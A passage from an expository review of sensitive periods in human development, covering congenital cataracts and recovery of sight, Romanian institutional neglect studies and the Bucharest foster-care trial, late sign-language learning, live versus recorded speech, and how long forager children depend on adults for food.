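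The threshold is about 8 per cent for adults with normal sight and about 40 per cent for adults born with cataracts in both eyes, even if surgeons removed the cataracts early. This is another sleeper effect, because normal infants show no sensitivity to the direction of motion until about two months old.

The patients with poor thresholds had missed the first three to eight months of sight, but those who developed cataracts after a period of normal sight had normal thresholds. Sources disagree about how early the youngest of this second group lost their sight. Hadad, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Motion perception*, say that as little as four to eight months of early sight is enough. Dormal, Lepore and Collignon (2012), in *Plasticity of the Dorsal “Spatial” Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals*, say the same group lost their sight at between 8 and 57 months. Eight months is the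 safer figure for how much early sight is enough.

| | Acuity | Global motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First measurable in normal infants | Birth | 2–3 months |
| Adult level in normal children | 4–7 years | About 12 years (estimates run from 3 to 16) |
| After cataracts in both eyes from birth | About 3.5 times worse than normal | About 5 times worse |
| After cataracts that began later | Worse than normal if they began before about age 10 | Normal after 8 months of early sight |
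| One eye deprived from birth, compared with both | Usually worse, unless the child wore a patch over the good eye for hours a day | Better: only about 1.6 times worse than normal |

The last row of the table is surprising, because a deprived eye usually does worse when it has to compete with a good one. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the brain area most involved in global motion combines signals from both eyes. The good eye could tune that area's cells from birth, and the deprived eye could use them after treatment. Patients who had a cataract in only one eye had equally small deficits in both eyes, which supports this explanation.

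Vision thus has several sensitive periods, at least one for each ability. Perception of global motion takes longer than acuity to mature, but about the first eight months of patterned vision seem to be enough to ensure that it develops.

Two men who regained sight after decades also fit this account. S.B., whom Gregory and Wallace studied, could see until he was ten months old, and M.M. until he was three. After surgery, both had great trouble recognising faces and objects but perceived motion fairly well. However, Dormal and colleagues point out that S.B. could see hand movements with one eye before his operation, so his motion perception may have survived because he never entirely stopped using it.

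### Faces

Early deprivation damages some parts of face perception but not others. Maurer and Lewis tested whether 11 patients who had missed the first two to six months of sight could pick out a face in a crude black-and-white image. They were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for people with normal sight. Another 17 patients could match expressions, directions of gaze and lip movements normally, even if they had missed the whole first year, but they made more errors than normal when they had to recognise the same person from a different angle.

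This seems to be because they are poor at judging the spacing of facial features. The team altered photographs of one woman, changing the shape of the eyes and mouth in some, the outline of the face in others, and only the distances between the features in the rest. Fourteen patients did as well as other people at detecting changes in shape and outline, but worse at detecting changes in spacing. Babies with normal eyes cannot detect even large changes in spacing at two months, so this too is a sleeper effect.

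People with normal sight also tend to see a face as a whole. If the top half of one face sits exactly above the bottom half of another, the two seem to merge, and viewers find it hard to tell whether two top halves are the same. Twelve patients who had been deprived of sight for their first three to six months, and who were on average 15 years old at testing, did not have this problem. They were more accurate than people with normal sight, so weak eyesight is unlikely to explain the result.

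Some of the spared abilities may also be less normal than they look. Maurer recorded electrical responses from the scalps of adult patients as they detected faces. The patients were as accurate as anyone else, but their responses were much larger than normal. In a related test, the responses were larger in patients who had been deprived for longer. In *Altered representation of facial expressions after early visual deprivation* (Gao, Maurer and Nishimura, 2013), ten patients rated how similar pairs of expressions were. Adults with normal sight separate excited emotions such as fear from quiet ones such as sadness, but the patients' ratings did not clearly show this distinction. The patients differed a good deal, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on spacing.

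Even a week without sight may have some effect. Chen and Monroy describe a study of 14 premature babies who wore eye covers for seven days during light treatment for jaundice. Afterwards, their preference for face-like patterns was weaker than before, and weaker than that of 15 premature babies who had not had the treatment. The study does not show that the change lasted.

Cataracts block the view of everything, so these patients cannot show whether babies need to see faces in particular. Yoichi Sugita studied this question in monkeys, and in 2008 he reported raising infant macaques for 6 to 24 months in an ordinary lit nursery where the keepers wore masks so that the monkeys never saw a face. When the monkeys first saw photographs, they looked at faces more than at objects and could tell individual faces apart, whether human or monkey. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces,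 they were good at telling faces of that kind apart and poor with the other kind. Maurer and Lewis concluded that early patterned vision of any sort prepares the brain for faces, and that the first faces an animal sees then specialise the brain for that kind of face.

Later evidence makes this conclusion less certain. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues scanned three macaques that they had raised without letting them see faces. Normal macaques have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to anything else. These three lacked face patches but had patches that responded to hands, and they looked at hands more than at faces. Both studies found that seeing faces shapes how monkeys process them. Their results conflict on whether monkeys prefer faces before they have seen any, and neither study included enough animals to settle the matter.

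### When surgeons should operate

For cataracts in both eyes, the most useful figures come from Eileen Birch and colleagues. *Visual outcomes of dense pediatric cataract surgery in eastern China* summarises their finding that, during the first 14 weeks of life, each three weeks of delay worsened later vision by about one line on the eye chart. Further delay, up to 31 weeks, made little difference. (The summary describes the patients as having a cataract in one eye, but the title of Birch's 2009 paper refers to both.) At that rate, a child treated after 14 weeks would lose between four and five lines. Each line of a standard research chart is about 26 per cent larger than the one below, so this child would need letters nearly three times as large as a child treated without delay.

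A cataract in one eye leaves less time for surgery than cataracts in both eyes. According to *Effect of Timing of Initial Cataract Surgery, Compliance to Amblyopia Therapy*, surgery at six to eight weeks can lead to near-normal acuity if the child also has a lens to focus the treated eye and wears a patch over the good eye. Maurer finds good results only after surgery in the first month and a great deal of patching. But very early surgery carries a higher risk of glaucoma, so many surgeons wait until a baby is at least four weeks old.

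The patch matters because the eyes compete. In Maurer's studies, one-year-olds whose parents had covered the good eye for more than three hours a day had normal acuity in the treated eye. With less patching, acuity was about half as good. Three children who had gone more than eight months without treatment and then wore the patch for less than three hours a day ended up with acuity nearly 15 times worse than the other children with a cataract in one eye. Many families evidently struggle to keep up the treatment. In *Long-Term Visual Acuity in Young Children After Lensectomy for Congenital Cataract*, 56 children treated for a cataract in one eye averaged 20/200 in that eye six years after surgery, while 117 treated for cataracts in both eyes averaged 20/50 in the better eye.

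In the same group of children, acuity was best in those who had surgery after their first birthday and worst in those who had it by four months. *Presentation, surgery and 1-year outcomes of childhood cataract surgery in Tanzania* also found good acuity in 61 of 86 children operated on at two or older, but in only 22 of 68 younger ones. However, children who have surgery later include many whose cataracts formed after birth or were never very dense, so they had more early sight. The Tanzanian children also took their test a year after surgery, when the younger ones were still too young to see as sharply as the others. These results therefore don't show that surgeons should wait.

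Treatment can still help after the best age for surgery has passed. *Longitudinal Visual Recovery and Exploratory Neuroimaging Findings in Pediatric Deprivation Amblyopia* followed 55 children aged five to eight who had had a cataract in one eye. Their acuity improved over six months of patching, glasses and training that used both eyes. Every child was treated, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without treatment. Maurer's group had seven adults, born with cataracts in both eyes, play a shooting game for 40 hours. Their acuity, motion perception and face perception improved. None of them reached normal levels, and some of the gain may have come from taking the tests twice.

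### Sight after years of blindness

In India, children born with cataracts have surgery at an average age of about four, and only a fifth have it in their first year, according to *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* (Sourav, Bottari and colleagues, 2020). Some wait much longer. Pawan Sinha, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up Project Prakash to find and treat such children and to study how they learn to see.

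The project made the first controlled test of Molyneux's question. In 2011 Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues reported on five patients aged 8 to 17, tested within two days of surgery. Each patient examined one shape, similar to a large toy brick, then had to pick it out from a choice of two. They were right 98 per cent of the time when they used touch for both steps, and 92 per cent when they used sight for both. But when they felt the first shape and had to find it by sight, they scored 58 per cent, little better than guessing. Three of them retook the test later and did far better, one after only five days.

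So the answer to Molyneux is no at first, but the newly sighted learn the connection between sight and touch within days. Pant, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) note in *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* that the five patients had not necessarily been blind from birth. Any who had seen as babies should have found the task easier, so this possibility, if anything, strengthens the "no". A better objection is that a patient might match two views of a brick by some small feature without seeing its solid shape. Failure to match touch to sight would then show how poorly the patients saw, and would do little to support Berkeley against Leibniz.

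Maimon and colleagues tested two Ethiopian boys, aged 11 and 13, four to five days after surgery for cataracts they had reportedly had from birth. Each boy matched touch to sight in nine trials out of ten, which is consistent with learning in a few days. There is some reason to doubt the boys' histories, because one could already see 6/6 (the metric form of 20/20) with one eye, far better than other patients treated so late. But neither boy could combine the two eyes' images to see depth, while four of the five children in the study who had only recently lost the sight of one eye could.

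Some abilities return quickly even after years of blindness. Pant and colleagues cite a study in which children who had surgery at eight or later were fooled by the Ponzo and Müller-Lyer illusions within 48 hours of the operation. In these illusions, surrounding lines make two equal lines look unequal, an effect many psychologists had thought people must learn. Sourav and colleagues list colour discrimination and the cortex's basic map of the visual field among the things that recover well. Other members of Project Prakash reported in 2014 that contrast sensitivity had improved in some patients after 8 to 17 years of blindness.

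Patients can also learn to make better use of what they see. Dormal and colleagues describe three patients who at first could not separate overlapping or shaded objects in a still picture but could do so as soon as the objects moved. Months later they could separate them in still pictures too.

People treated late have lasting trouble recognising faces, Sinha says in the National Eye Institute's *NIH funded study proposes blurry vision babies may guide brain development*. They also often fail to see illusory contours, the edges that most people see where one shape seems to partly cover several others. Pant and colleagues cite one study that found this problem in people who had missed more than five or six months of early sight, and another that found it in people treated after the age of five.

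These patients show that there is no single age after which a child cannot learn to see. Some abilities can still develop after years of delay, but fine acuity and expert face recognition probably never become normal. But like the patients in the older reports, hardly any of them were completely blind before surgery, so their recovery may not show the effects of total darkness.

### Touch that depends on early sight

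Early vision also affects how people perceive touch. If you cross your hands and someone taps each in quick succession, you will often get the order of the taps wrong. This is because the brain automatically locates each tap in the space you see, where your right hand is on the left. People blind from birth make this mistake no more often with their hands crossed than uncrossed.

In *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026) tested 19 people born with cataracts in both eyes, who had surgery between the ages of two months and 21 years, and 13 people whose cataracts had developed in childhood. Each participant felt a brief vibration on each index finger and lifted a foot to show which side came first. Crossing the hands made the task harder for people with normal sight and for those with later cataracts. It made no significant difference to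 those born with cataracts, who responded as people blind from birth do.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers mixed the pairs of vibrations with pairs that included sounds, so that participants had to attend to places in the room. This time, crossing the hands impaired people born with cataracts about as much as everyone else. They could relate touch to visual space when the task encouraged it, but did not do so automatically.

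Children with normal sight do not make this link automatically until about the age of six, so its absence after early deprivation is another sleeper effect. Badde and colleagues found no sign that earlier surgery helped, but only 12 of their participants born with cataracts took the touch-only test. An earlier study found normal effects in children treated within their first five months. The period in which sight establishes the link may therefore end between five months and two years.

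### Whether the eyes are to blame

Other eye problems, rather than a lack of early sight, may explain the poor results of patients treated for cataracts. These patients have lost their natural lenses, and a contact lens cannot change its focus as they look from near to far. Many also have nystagmus, a constant involuntary movement of the eyes that can blur the image. Of the ten adults whom Gao and colleagues tested, eight had nystagmus and six had glaucoma, though drugs had kept the glaucoma from damaging the retina.

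The loss of the lenses cannot explain all of these deficits, because people with later cataracts have also lost their lenses, yet they see global motion normally and relate touch to visual space automatically. Many of those tested on motion also had abnormal acuity, so a blurred image is not enough to produce the motion deficit.

Nystagmus is harder to exclude, since it is much more common in people born with cataracts. But it should affect everything a patient looks at. Maurer and Lewis tested ten patients, who were worse than normal at judging spacing in human faces but normal with monkey faces and houses. Nystagmus also cannot explain the results when people feel vibrations on their fingers. Sourav and colleagues used broad stripes that these patients can see, and made them appear suddenly, because nystagmus does not suppress the brain's response to such a display. The cortex's first response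 arrived at the normal time, but the next one, which probably comes from areas that process the image further, was weaker than in people who developed cataracts later.

The objection is stronger for acuity, because a moving or poorly focused image would directly limit the finest stripes a person can see. Monkeys provide some evidence that the cortex also limits acuity. After early deprivation, their retinas are normal by every measure, but many cells in the visual cortex respond sluggishly and distinguish fine detail poorly. One of Gao's patients, a 32-year-old woman who had missed the first 129 days of sight, had an acuity of 20/50 in one eye and 20/63 in the other, although she had neither nystagmus nor glaucoma.

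## Children without steady caregivers: what neglect and its repair show

Babies without a steady caregiver usually lack several things at once, such as food, medicine, toys, conversation and an adult who knows them, whereas babies with cataracts may lack little besides patterned vision. The first people to argue that care itself is essential had not separated its effects from those of the other things these babies lacked.

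### Spitz, Bowlby and Harlow

In 1945 the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared babies in a foundling home, where one nurse looked after about eight of them, with babies in a prison nursery whose own mothers looked after them. Over the first year the foundlings' average score on a test of development fell from 124 to 72, where 100 is normal for age. The prison babies' average stayed slightly above 100. More than a third of the foundlings died within about two years, many of them from measles. But besides lacking their mothers, the foundlings had little to look at except the ceiling, because staff hung sheets over the sides of the cots.

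The British psychiatrist John Bowlby argued in a 1951 report for the World Health Organization that a young child needs a warm, continuous relationship with its mother or a permanent substitute. Part of his evidence came from 44 young thieves he had seen at a London clinic. He judged 14 of them "affectionless", and 12 of those had spent long periods away from their mothers in early childhood, compared with 5 of the other 30. Bowlby made the diagnoses himself and knew the family histories. Long separations also tend to follow illness, death or trouble at home, which might themselves harm a child.

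In 1958 the American psychologist Harry Harlow described infant macaques that he had taken from their mothers and given two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants clung to the cloth dummy for most of the day, even when only the wire one supplied milk, so their attachment did not depend on food. But monkeys that grew up with a cloth dummy still behaved abnormally with other monkeys, and those kept for six months or more with neither a mother nor any other company were worse. In the early 1970s Harlow and Stephen Suomi found that isolated monkeys recovered much of their social behaviour after living with younger, normal monkeys.

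### The Romanian adoptees

When Romania's communist government fell in December 1989, tens of thousands of children were living in its institutions. They had too little food, very poor hygiene and hardly any individual attention, and many spent their days in cots without toys. British families adopted some of them over the next three years. Michael Rutter, a psychiatrist who had criticised Bowlby for treating many different kinds of loss as one, began following the adopted children in the English and Romanian Adoptees study.

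*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) follows these adoptees to ages 22 to 25. The study began with 165 Romanian children who had reached Britain aged between two weeks and 43 months. Of these, 98 had spent more than six months in an institution and 67 had spent less, including 21 who came straight from their homes. The comparison group was 52 children born in Britain who had not suffered deprivation and had joined their adoptive families before they were six months old.

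The Romanian children who spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees on most measures at most ages. Those who spent more than six months had higher rates of inattention and overactivity, problems resembling autism, and disinhibited social engagement, which means being too friendly and intrusive with strangers. These problems persisted into their twenties. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of the Romanian children reached the clinical threshold on a standard autism interview by the age of six, and eight more passed the cutoff on a questionnaire at about 11.

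At ages 6 and 11, many more of the long-deprived children than of the British adoptees had an IQ below 80, but by their early twenties the difference had disappeared. Emotional problems, by contrast, were equally common in all groups at age 6 but three to four times as common in the long-deprived group by young adulthood. This may be a sleeper effect like those in children treated for cataracts. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues also suggest that years of living with the earlier problems could have caused the later ones.

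The long-deprived group also had more trouble with work and mental health:

| | British adoptees | Romanian, under 6 months | Romanian, over 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployed as young adults | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| No qualifications beyond the exams taken at 16 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| Used mental health services at 15–23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |

The middle column suggests that a short stay may have done some harm, but with groups of this size, its differences from the British figures could be due to chance. Even among the 72 long-deprived adoptees who took part as adults, 15 had never met the criteria for any of the measured problems.

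Brain scans also show a lasting difference. Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020), in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones as young adults. The Romanian adoptees' brains were on average 8.6 per cent smaller, and each extra month of deprivation was associated with a further reduction of 3 cubic centimetres, or 0.27 per cent. Romanian children in the study had spent an average of 12.5 months in deprivation, which at that rate would account for only about 3.4 of the 8.6 per cent. If the people scanned were typical of the study, either the first months do more harm than later ones or the two groups differed in some other way, perhaps from before birth.

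The scanned Romanian adoptees also had an average IQ 11 points lower than the British ones, which makes the recovery in intelligence look less complete. Few of the long-deprived adoptees still scored below 80 as adults, but a group can have a normal number of very low scores and still have a lower average.

The children who left before the six-month threshold then had years of good care. Their results show that such care can make up for up to six months of severe neglect, not that babies don't need care in those months. In vision, missing only the first two months of patterned input leaves a lasting deficit in acuity. We can't tell whether the threshold depends on the child's age or on the length of neglect, because nearly all the children entered institutions soon after birth, so their age on leaving was about the same as the time they had spent there. The cataract researchers could separate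 age from duration by studying children who lost their sight later, but this study has no comparable group.

Help after adoption may make some difference. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues report that adoptees who had received therapy or special schooling by the age of 11 tended to improve more afterwards. However, the children with the most autism symptoms were the most likely to get this help and also had the most room to improve.

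### The Bucharest trial

Every child in the adoptees study left Romania, so the study can show which problems outlast adoption but not how much adoption helped. Measuring that requires a comparison with children who stayed behind. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah chose at random which children would leave their institutions.

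The team screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with conditions such as genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. The remaining 136 were between 6 and 31 months old. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to decide who would go to foster families and who would continue with the usual care. Foster care barely existed in Bucharest, so they recruited 56 families, paid them and gave them regular help from social workers. They also followed 72 children of similar age who had always lived with their own families.

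| | Foster care | Usual care | Never in an institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securely attached at 42 months | 49% | 18% | 65% |
| Average IQ at 54 months | 81 | 73 | 109 |
| Average IQ at 18 years | 73 | 65 | 95 |

A securely attached child turns to its caregiver for comfort when upset and goes back to exploring once reassured. The figures at 18 come from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022), based on tests of 95 of the 136 children. The estimated gain from foster care was 9 IQ points, or 0.6 of a standard deviation, though with so few people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 17 points. The gain had been about the same size at 54 months, whereas the benefits of many programmes for young children fade.

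The analysis compares children by the group they were randomly assigned to, regardless of where they lived later. Romania was expanding its own family care, and by age 18 all but 13 of the usual-care group had moved to some kind of family. The trial therefore compared early foster care with a mixture of institutional care and later family life, so it probably understates the difference between growing up in a family and growing up in an institution.

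Foster care reduced some psychiatric symptoms more than others. At 54 months, 22 per cent of the foster group had an anxiety or depressive disorder, compared with 44 per cent of the usual-care group. Across all the follow-ups, foster care most clearly reduced two conditions linked to neglect: disinhibited social engagement and reactive attachment disorder, in which a child seldom seeks comfort from anyone. The effects on these conditions and on IQ ranged from 0.35 to 0.60 of a standard deviation. Aggression and rule-breaking differed between the groups only in adolescence. Foster care had no clear effect on inattention and overactivity, which persisted in the British adoptees.

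Children who joined foster families earlier did better at first. At 42 months, those who had moved before they were 18 months old scored about 94 on a developmental test, those who had moved between 18 and 24 months scored 89, and those who had moved later scored about 80. *Timing of Intervention Affects Brain Electrical Activity in Children* reports a similar pattern in scalp recordings at age eight. A rhythm linked to alertness was close to normal in children who had moved before their second birthday, but weaker in those who had moved later. By age 18, the effect of age at placement on IQ was small and uncertain. Each month of delay was associated with a score 0.8 points lower, and age at placement accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

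As the children grew up, it mattered more whether they had stayed with the same foster family. By the last adolescent follow-up, more than half had left their original foster family, and those who had stayed did better on average. But the researchers did not assign stability at random, and families may have found it harder to keep children with more difficulties.

The two newest reports on the trial are mixed. PsyPost's *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* describes better everyday functioning in the foster group at 18. But Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, examined 139 participants at about 22 and found that the foster group was heavier for its height and had larger waists than the usual-care group. They suspect this came from rapid growth when underfed children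 joined families. Blood pressure did not differ between the groups, and although more of the foster group had a cluster of warning signs for heart disease and diabetes, that difference could be due to chance.

### Whether the trial was ethical

Doctors who run a trial are normally supposed to be unsure which treatment is better, but by 2001 there was good reason to think that institutions harmed young children. Critics asked how researchers could leave half of the children there, especially since these children had no parents to speak for them.

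The bioethicists Joseph Millum and Ezekiel Emanuel defended the trial in *Science* in 2007. The strongest argument for it is that no child lost a foster home by taking part. Almost no foster homes were available, and the researchers could fund foster care for only some of the children. They also agreed not to interfere if the authorities wanted to move a child in the usual-care group to a family. Romanian officials had not been convinced that foster care was better or affordable, so the results could affect policy. Romania later banned institutional care for most children under two.

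Mens and colleagues list approvals from an ethics committee in Bucharest, the city's child protection commissions and the investigators' American institutions. These approvals do not settle whether it was right to use the children in the trial. Their legal guardians consented, but in many cases the guardian was part of the state system that had placed the child in an institution. The same trial would be hard to design today, because its results removed much of the doubt that justified it.

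### Food, pregnancy and selection

The two Romanian studies are much better evidence that care matters than anything Spitz or Bowlby had, but children in institutions may do badly for other reasons. They may have been underfed or harmed in the womb, or adopters may have chosen healthier babies and left them behind.

The last explanation is fairly weak for the adoptees. *Do natural experiments have an important future* points out that hardly any children left the institutions before the government fell, so how long a child stayed depended mainly on when it was born. According to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, the average child had entered at about ten days old, too early for most disabilities to be the reason. Deaths might even have biased the results the other way, because the children who stayed longest may have been the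 hardiest. By some estimates, infections killed 40 per cent of the children in an institution each winter.

Harm before birth is harder to exclude. Among children whose birth weight was known, 12 per cent of the British adoptees weighed under 2.5 kilograms at birth, compared with 22 per cent of the Romanians who left early and 33 per cent of those who stayed longer. The difference between the two Romanian groups could be due to chance, and adjusting for birth weight did not change the results. But birth weight is a crude measure, and the researchers knew little about whether the mothers had smoked, drunk or been under severe stress.

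Malnutrition is the most serious alternative explanation, because many of the adoptees arrived badly underweight. In 2008 Sonuga-Barke and others reported that children who had spent more than six months in an institution had smaller heads and more psychological problems even if their weight was near normal on arrival. Mackes and colleagues found that adjusting for weight at adoption did not remove the link between months of deprivation and brain size. But nobody had recorded what the children ate, and a child of normal weight can still lack iron or iodine.

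Random assignment in Bucharest deals with most of these problems. Drawing names from a hat kept adopters' preferences out of the choice and should have left the two groups with similar genes, pregnancies and early diets, apart from chance differences. Foster care therefore very probably caused the 9-point gain. But chance did not decide which children entered institutions, so the 26-point gap between all the institutionalised children and those who had always lived with their families does not measure the effect of institutions. About 24 per cent of the institutionalised children had been born underweight, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

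Random assignment does not show which part of foster care helped. The families offered affection, different food, more conversation and perhaps better schools. Humphreys and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how the two groups differed in early childhood. Statistically, the quality of caregiving accounted for 49 per cent of the gain in IQ and attachment security for 71 per cent (the two overlap). Height, weight and head size did not account for the gain. This only slightly favours care over food as the explanation, because a livelier child may draw better care and also score higher later, and *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* warns that a child's height can catch up while its brain does not.

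The children's later homes may partly explain why the British adoptees' IQ recovery lasted while the Bucharest children had low scores at 18. Only one of the British adoptions broke down before the child was 18, while most of the foster placements in Bucharest had ended by then. The tests also differed. Humphreys and colleagues gave the 18-year-olds a children's test because some had scored too low at earlier ages for an adult test to be useful. This makes the absolute scores unreliable but should affect the comparison between the groups much less.

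### Deaf children who meet a sign language late

Some deaf children have enough food and devoted parents but no language they can fully perceive. According to *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language*, 90 to 95 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents, and most of these children do not see a sign language in early childhood. Lip-reading gives them only part of what people say, because many of the movements of speech are hidden inside the mouth.

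*American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes a study of 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language every day for at least 30 years. They understood basic word order almost perfectly, whatever age they had started learning the language. But those who had started after age 12 made errors with morphology, the changes to a sign that show, for example, who did what to whom. They left out required parts or used fixed forms. Even people who had started at four to six did worse than those who had signed with deaf parents from birth. These native signers were also deaf, so deafness alone could not explain the errors.

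More recent work suggests that word order is not always spared. *Argument ordering in simple sentences* found that age of first exposure affects even simple sentences. *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* describes another experiment, in which later learners of American Sign Language were more likely to accept ungrammatical sentences, and errors increased with complexity. A study of British signers partly replicated this result, but another study found no robust effect. Clumsy hands probably don't explain late learners' difficulties, since *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition* (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025) found that starting late affected how people produced real signs but not invented ones.

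In 1993, Rachel Mayberry tested whether any language, first or second, is hard to learn after childhood. She compared two groups of deaf adults who had learned to sign at similar ages. One group had been born deaf and had little earlier language, while the other had spoken English before losing their hearing. The second group was much better at remembering and repeating signed sentences. Their early first language, though spoken, had helped them learn another later. Being loved and fed as children had not given the first group the same advantage, although they may also have had worse schooling.

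### Live and recorded speech

A child can also hear plenty of language and learn little from it. Young babies can distinguish many speech sounds that their own language does not use, but this ability declines between about 6 and 12 months. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu tested whether American nine-month-olds could keep or regain this ability for Mandarin sounds.

The babies had 12 sessions of about 25 minutes over four weeks. In one group, Mandarin speakers played with them and read to them in person. According to *The Developing Social Brain*, a second group watched films of the same speakers and a third heard only the audio, with the same content for the same amount of time. The researchers then trained each baby to turn its head when one sound changed to another. Babies who had met the speakers distinguished two similar Mandarin consonants about as well as babies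 growing up in Taiwan. Those who had watched or listened to recordings did no better than babies who had heard only English.

So exposure to the sounds was not enough. But each group had only about 16 babies, and the live speakers also held the babies' attention better. The same objection applies to Held and Hein's experiment on kittens. According to *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing*, Kuhl's explanation is that live, responsive interaction itself influences which sounds a baby learns to distinguish.

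An experiment with older children suggests that an adult's responsiveness matters more than their physical presence. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues taught new verbs to children aged 24 to 30 months. The children learned about as well from an adult on a video call, who could react to them, as from one in the room, but they did not learn from a recording of an adult talking to another child. Similarly, *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* cites hearing children whose deaf parents tried, without success, to teach them spoken English by television.

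Babies can learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes babies who got better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and one-year-olds who regained sensitivity to foreign rhythms from a CD played at home. Babies may need a responsive partner more for learning speech than for learning faces or rhythms, perhaps because a listener has to work out what the speaker is attending to.

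### What a caregiver supplies

A caregiver does more than keep a child alive and put things in front of it, most clearly by responding to what the child has just done. An adult on a video call can pause when a toddler looks away, and a foster parent can learn what calms a particular child. A nurse with eight babies can respond this way much less, and a recording cannot respond at all. A caregiver also has to provide language in a form the child can perceive, which for many deaf children means the caregiver has to learn to sign.

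The caregiver does not have to be the child's mother, as Bowlby acknowledged. Foster and adoptive parents helped these children a great deal, and in foraging societies many people share the care of a child. Having the same caregivers for years probably helps, although the Bucharest evidence for this is only a correlation.

It is less clear how good the care has to be. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues note that differences between the British adoptive families have so far explained little about how the children turned out, probably because nearly all the families functioned well. Studies of extreme neglect can show that a child needs a responsive adult, but not how much better excellent care is than ordinary care.

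## How many years pass before a person can manage alone

The age at which a person can manage alone depends on the measure. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) describes a six-year-old among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who reportedly gathered 7,000 calories of figs a day, several times what the child could have eaten. But foragers generally don't produce as much food as they eat until their late teens or later, and hunters peak in their early thirties. Most countries treat people as adults at 18. Babies are helpless in their first year by any of these measures.

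### Food produced and food eaten

Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) made the most careful attempt to measure dependence, by counting calories. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* combines records from the Hadza, the Ache of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela. Among the Ache and Hiwi, researchers had weighed the food that people of each age and sex brought in. Kaplan and colleagues used body weight and the group's total production to estimate how much each person ate.

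No children in the three groups produced as much food as they ate until their mid to late teens. By 15, they had eaten more than 25 per cent of the food they could expect to eat in a lifetime but had produced less than 5 per cent of what they would ever produce. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, estimate that people eat more than they produce for about the first 20 years of life, and that the gap is widest at about 14. People also use the round figure of 20 years when they compare the energy it takes to raise a human with the energy it takes to train an AI model, and it fits this measure fairly well. Chimpanzees feed themselves from about age five, when they stop nursing.

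A rough yearly balance for the Ache shows the size of the deficit. *Energetic demand of multiple dependents and the evolution of slow human growth* (Gurven and Walker, 2005) estimates that an Ache child eats a little over 1,500 calories a day from age 5 to 15, and a 60-kilogram man about 2,740. By its figures, Ache children cover only about 19 per cent of their food needs up to the age of 18, and an eight-year-old presumably covers less. Boys of 15 to 17 bring in 440 calories of meat a day, according to *The Evolution of the Human Life Course* (Kaplan, 1997). The table's figure for what such a boy eats, 2,300 calories a day, is an assumption.

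| | Eats per day | Produces per day | Balance over a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child of 8 | 1,500 | 0 to 290 | −550,000 to −440,000 |
| Boy of 16 | 2,300 | 440 to 1,080 | −680,000 to −450,000 |
| Adult man | 2,740 | 5,590 | +1,040,000 |

The lower figure for the boy's output counts only meat, and the higher one adds as much honey and other food as a grown man collects. The figure for the man comes mostly from forest trips of 3 to 15 days, so his average over a whole year may be lower. Women and the other two groups bring the average down. Kaplan and Robson find that the surplus peaks around age 45, at about 1,750 calories a day. That is about 640,000 calories a year, enough to support one eight-year-old and part of another.

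This measure reflects how people divide their work as well as what they can do. Kaplan reports that Hiwi women eat more food than they produce until they are past childbearing. They can cope as adults, but they spend much of their time looking after children and preparing food that others have caught.

More recent work suggests that children produce more than the early records showed. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) notes that researchers often counted only the food that reached camp. When researchers followed Hadza children on foraging trips, the children often gathered more in a day than an adult needs. In Hagen's simulations of forager families, dependent children produced on average 60 per cent of what they ate, though that figure depends on the range of learning speeds he assumed. In most of the simulations, the population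 could not have fed itself without the children's work.

How much food children can collect also depends heavily on the season. Ache children collect five times as many calories a day when fruit is ripe as in the rest of the year. Teenage Hadza girls collected 1,650 calories a day in the wet season and 610 in the dry. A ten-year-old may therefore be able to feed itself for weeks at a time but not for a whole year.

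### The age of peak skill

The evidence on adults is much better for hunting. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 locations. On average, hunters were most productive between 30 and 35 and stayed highly skilled through much of adulthood, though this pattern varied a good deal between people and places. Hunters in the same place differed more in how fast their skill declined than in how fast it grew.

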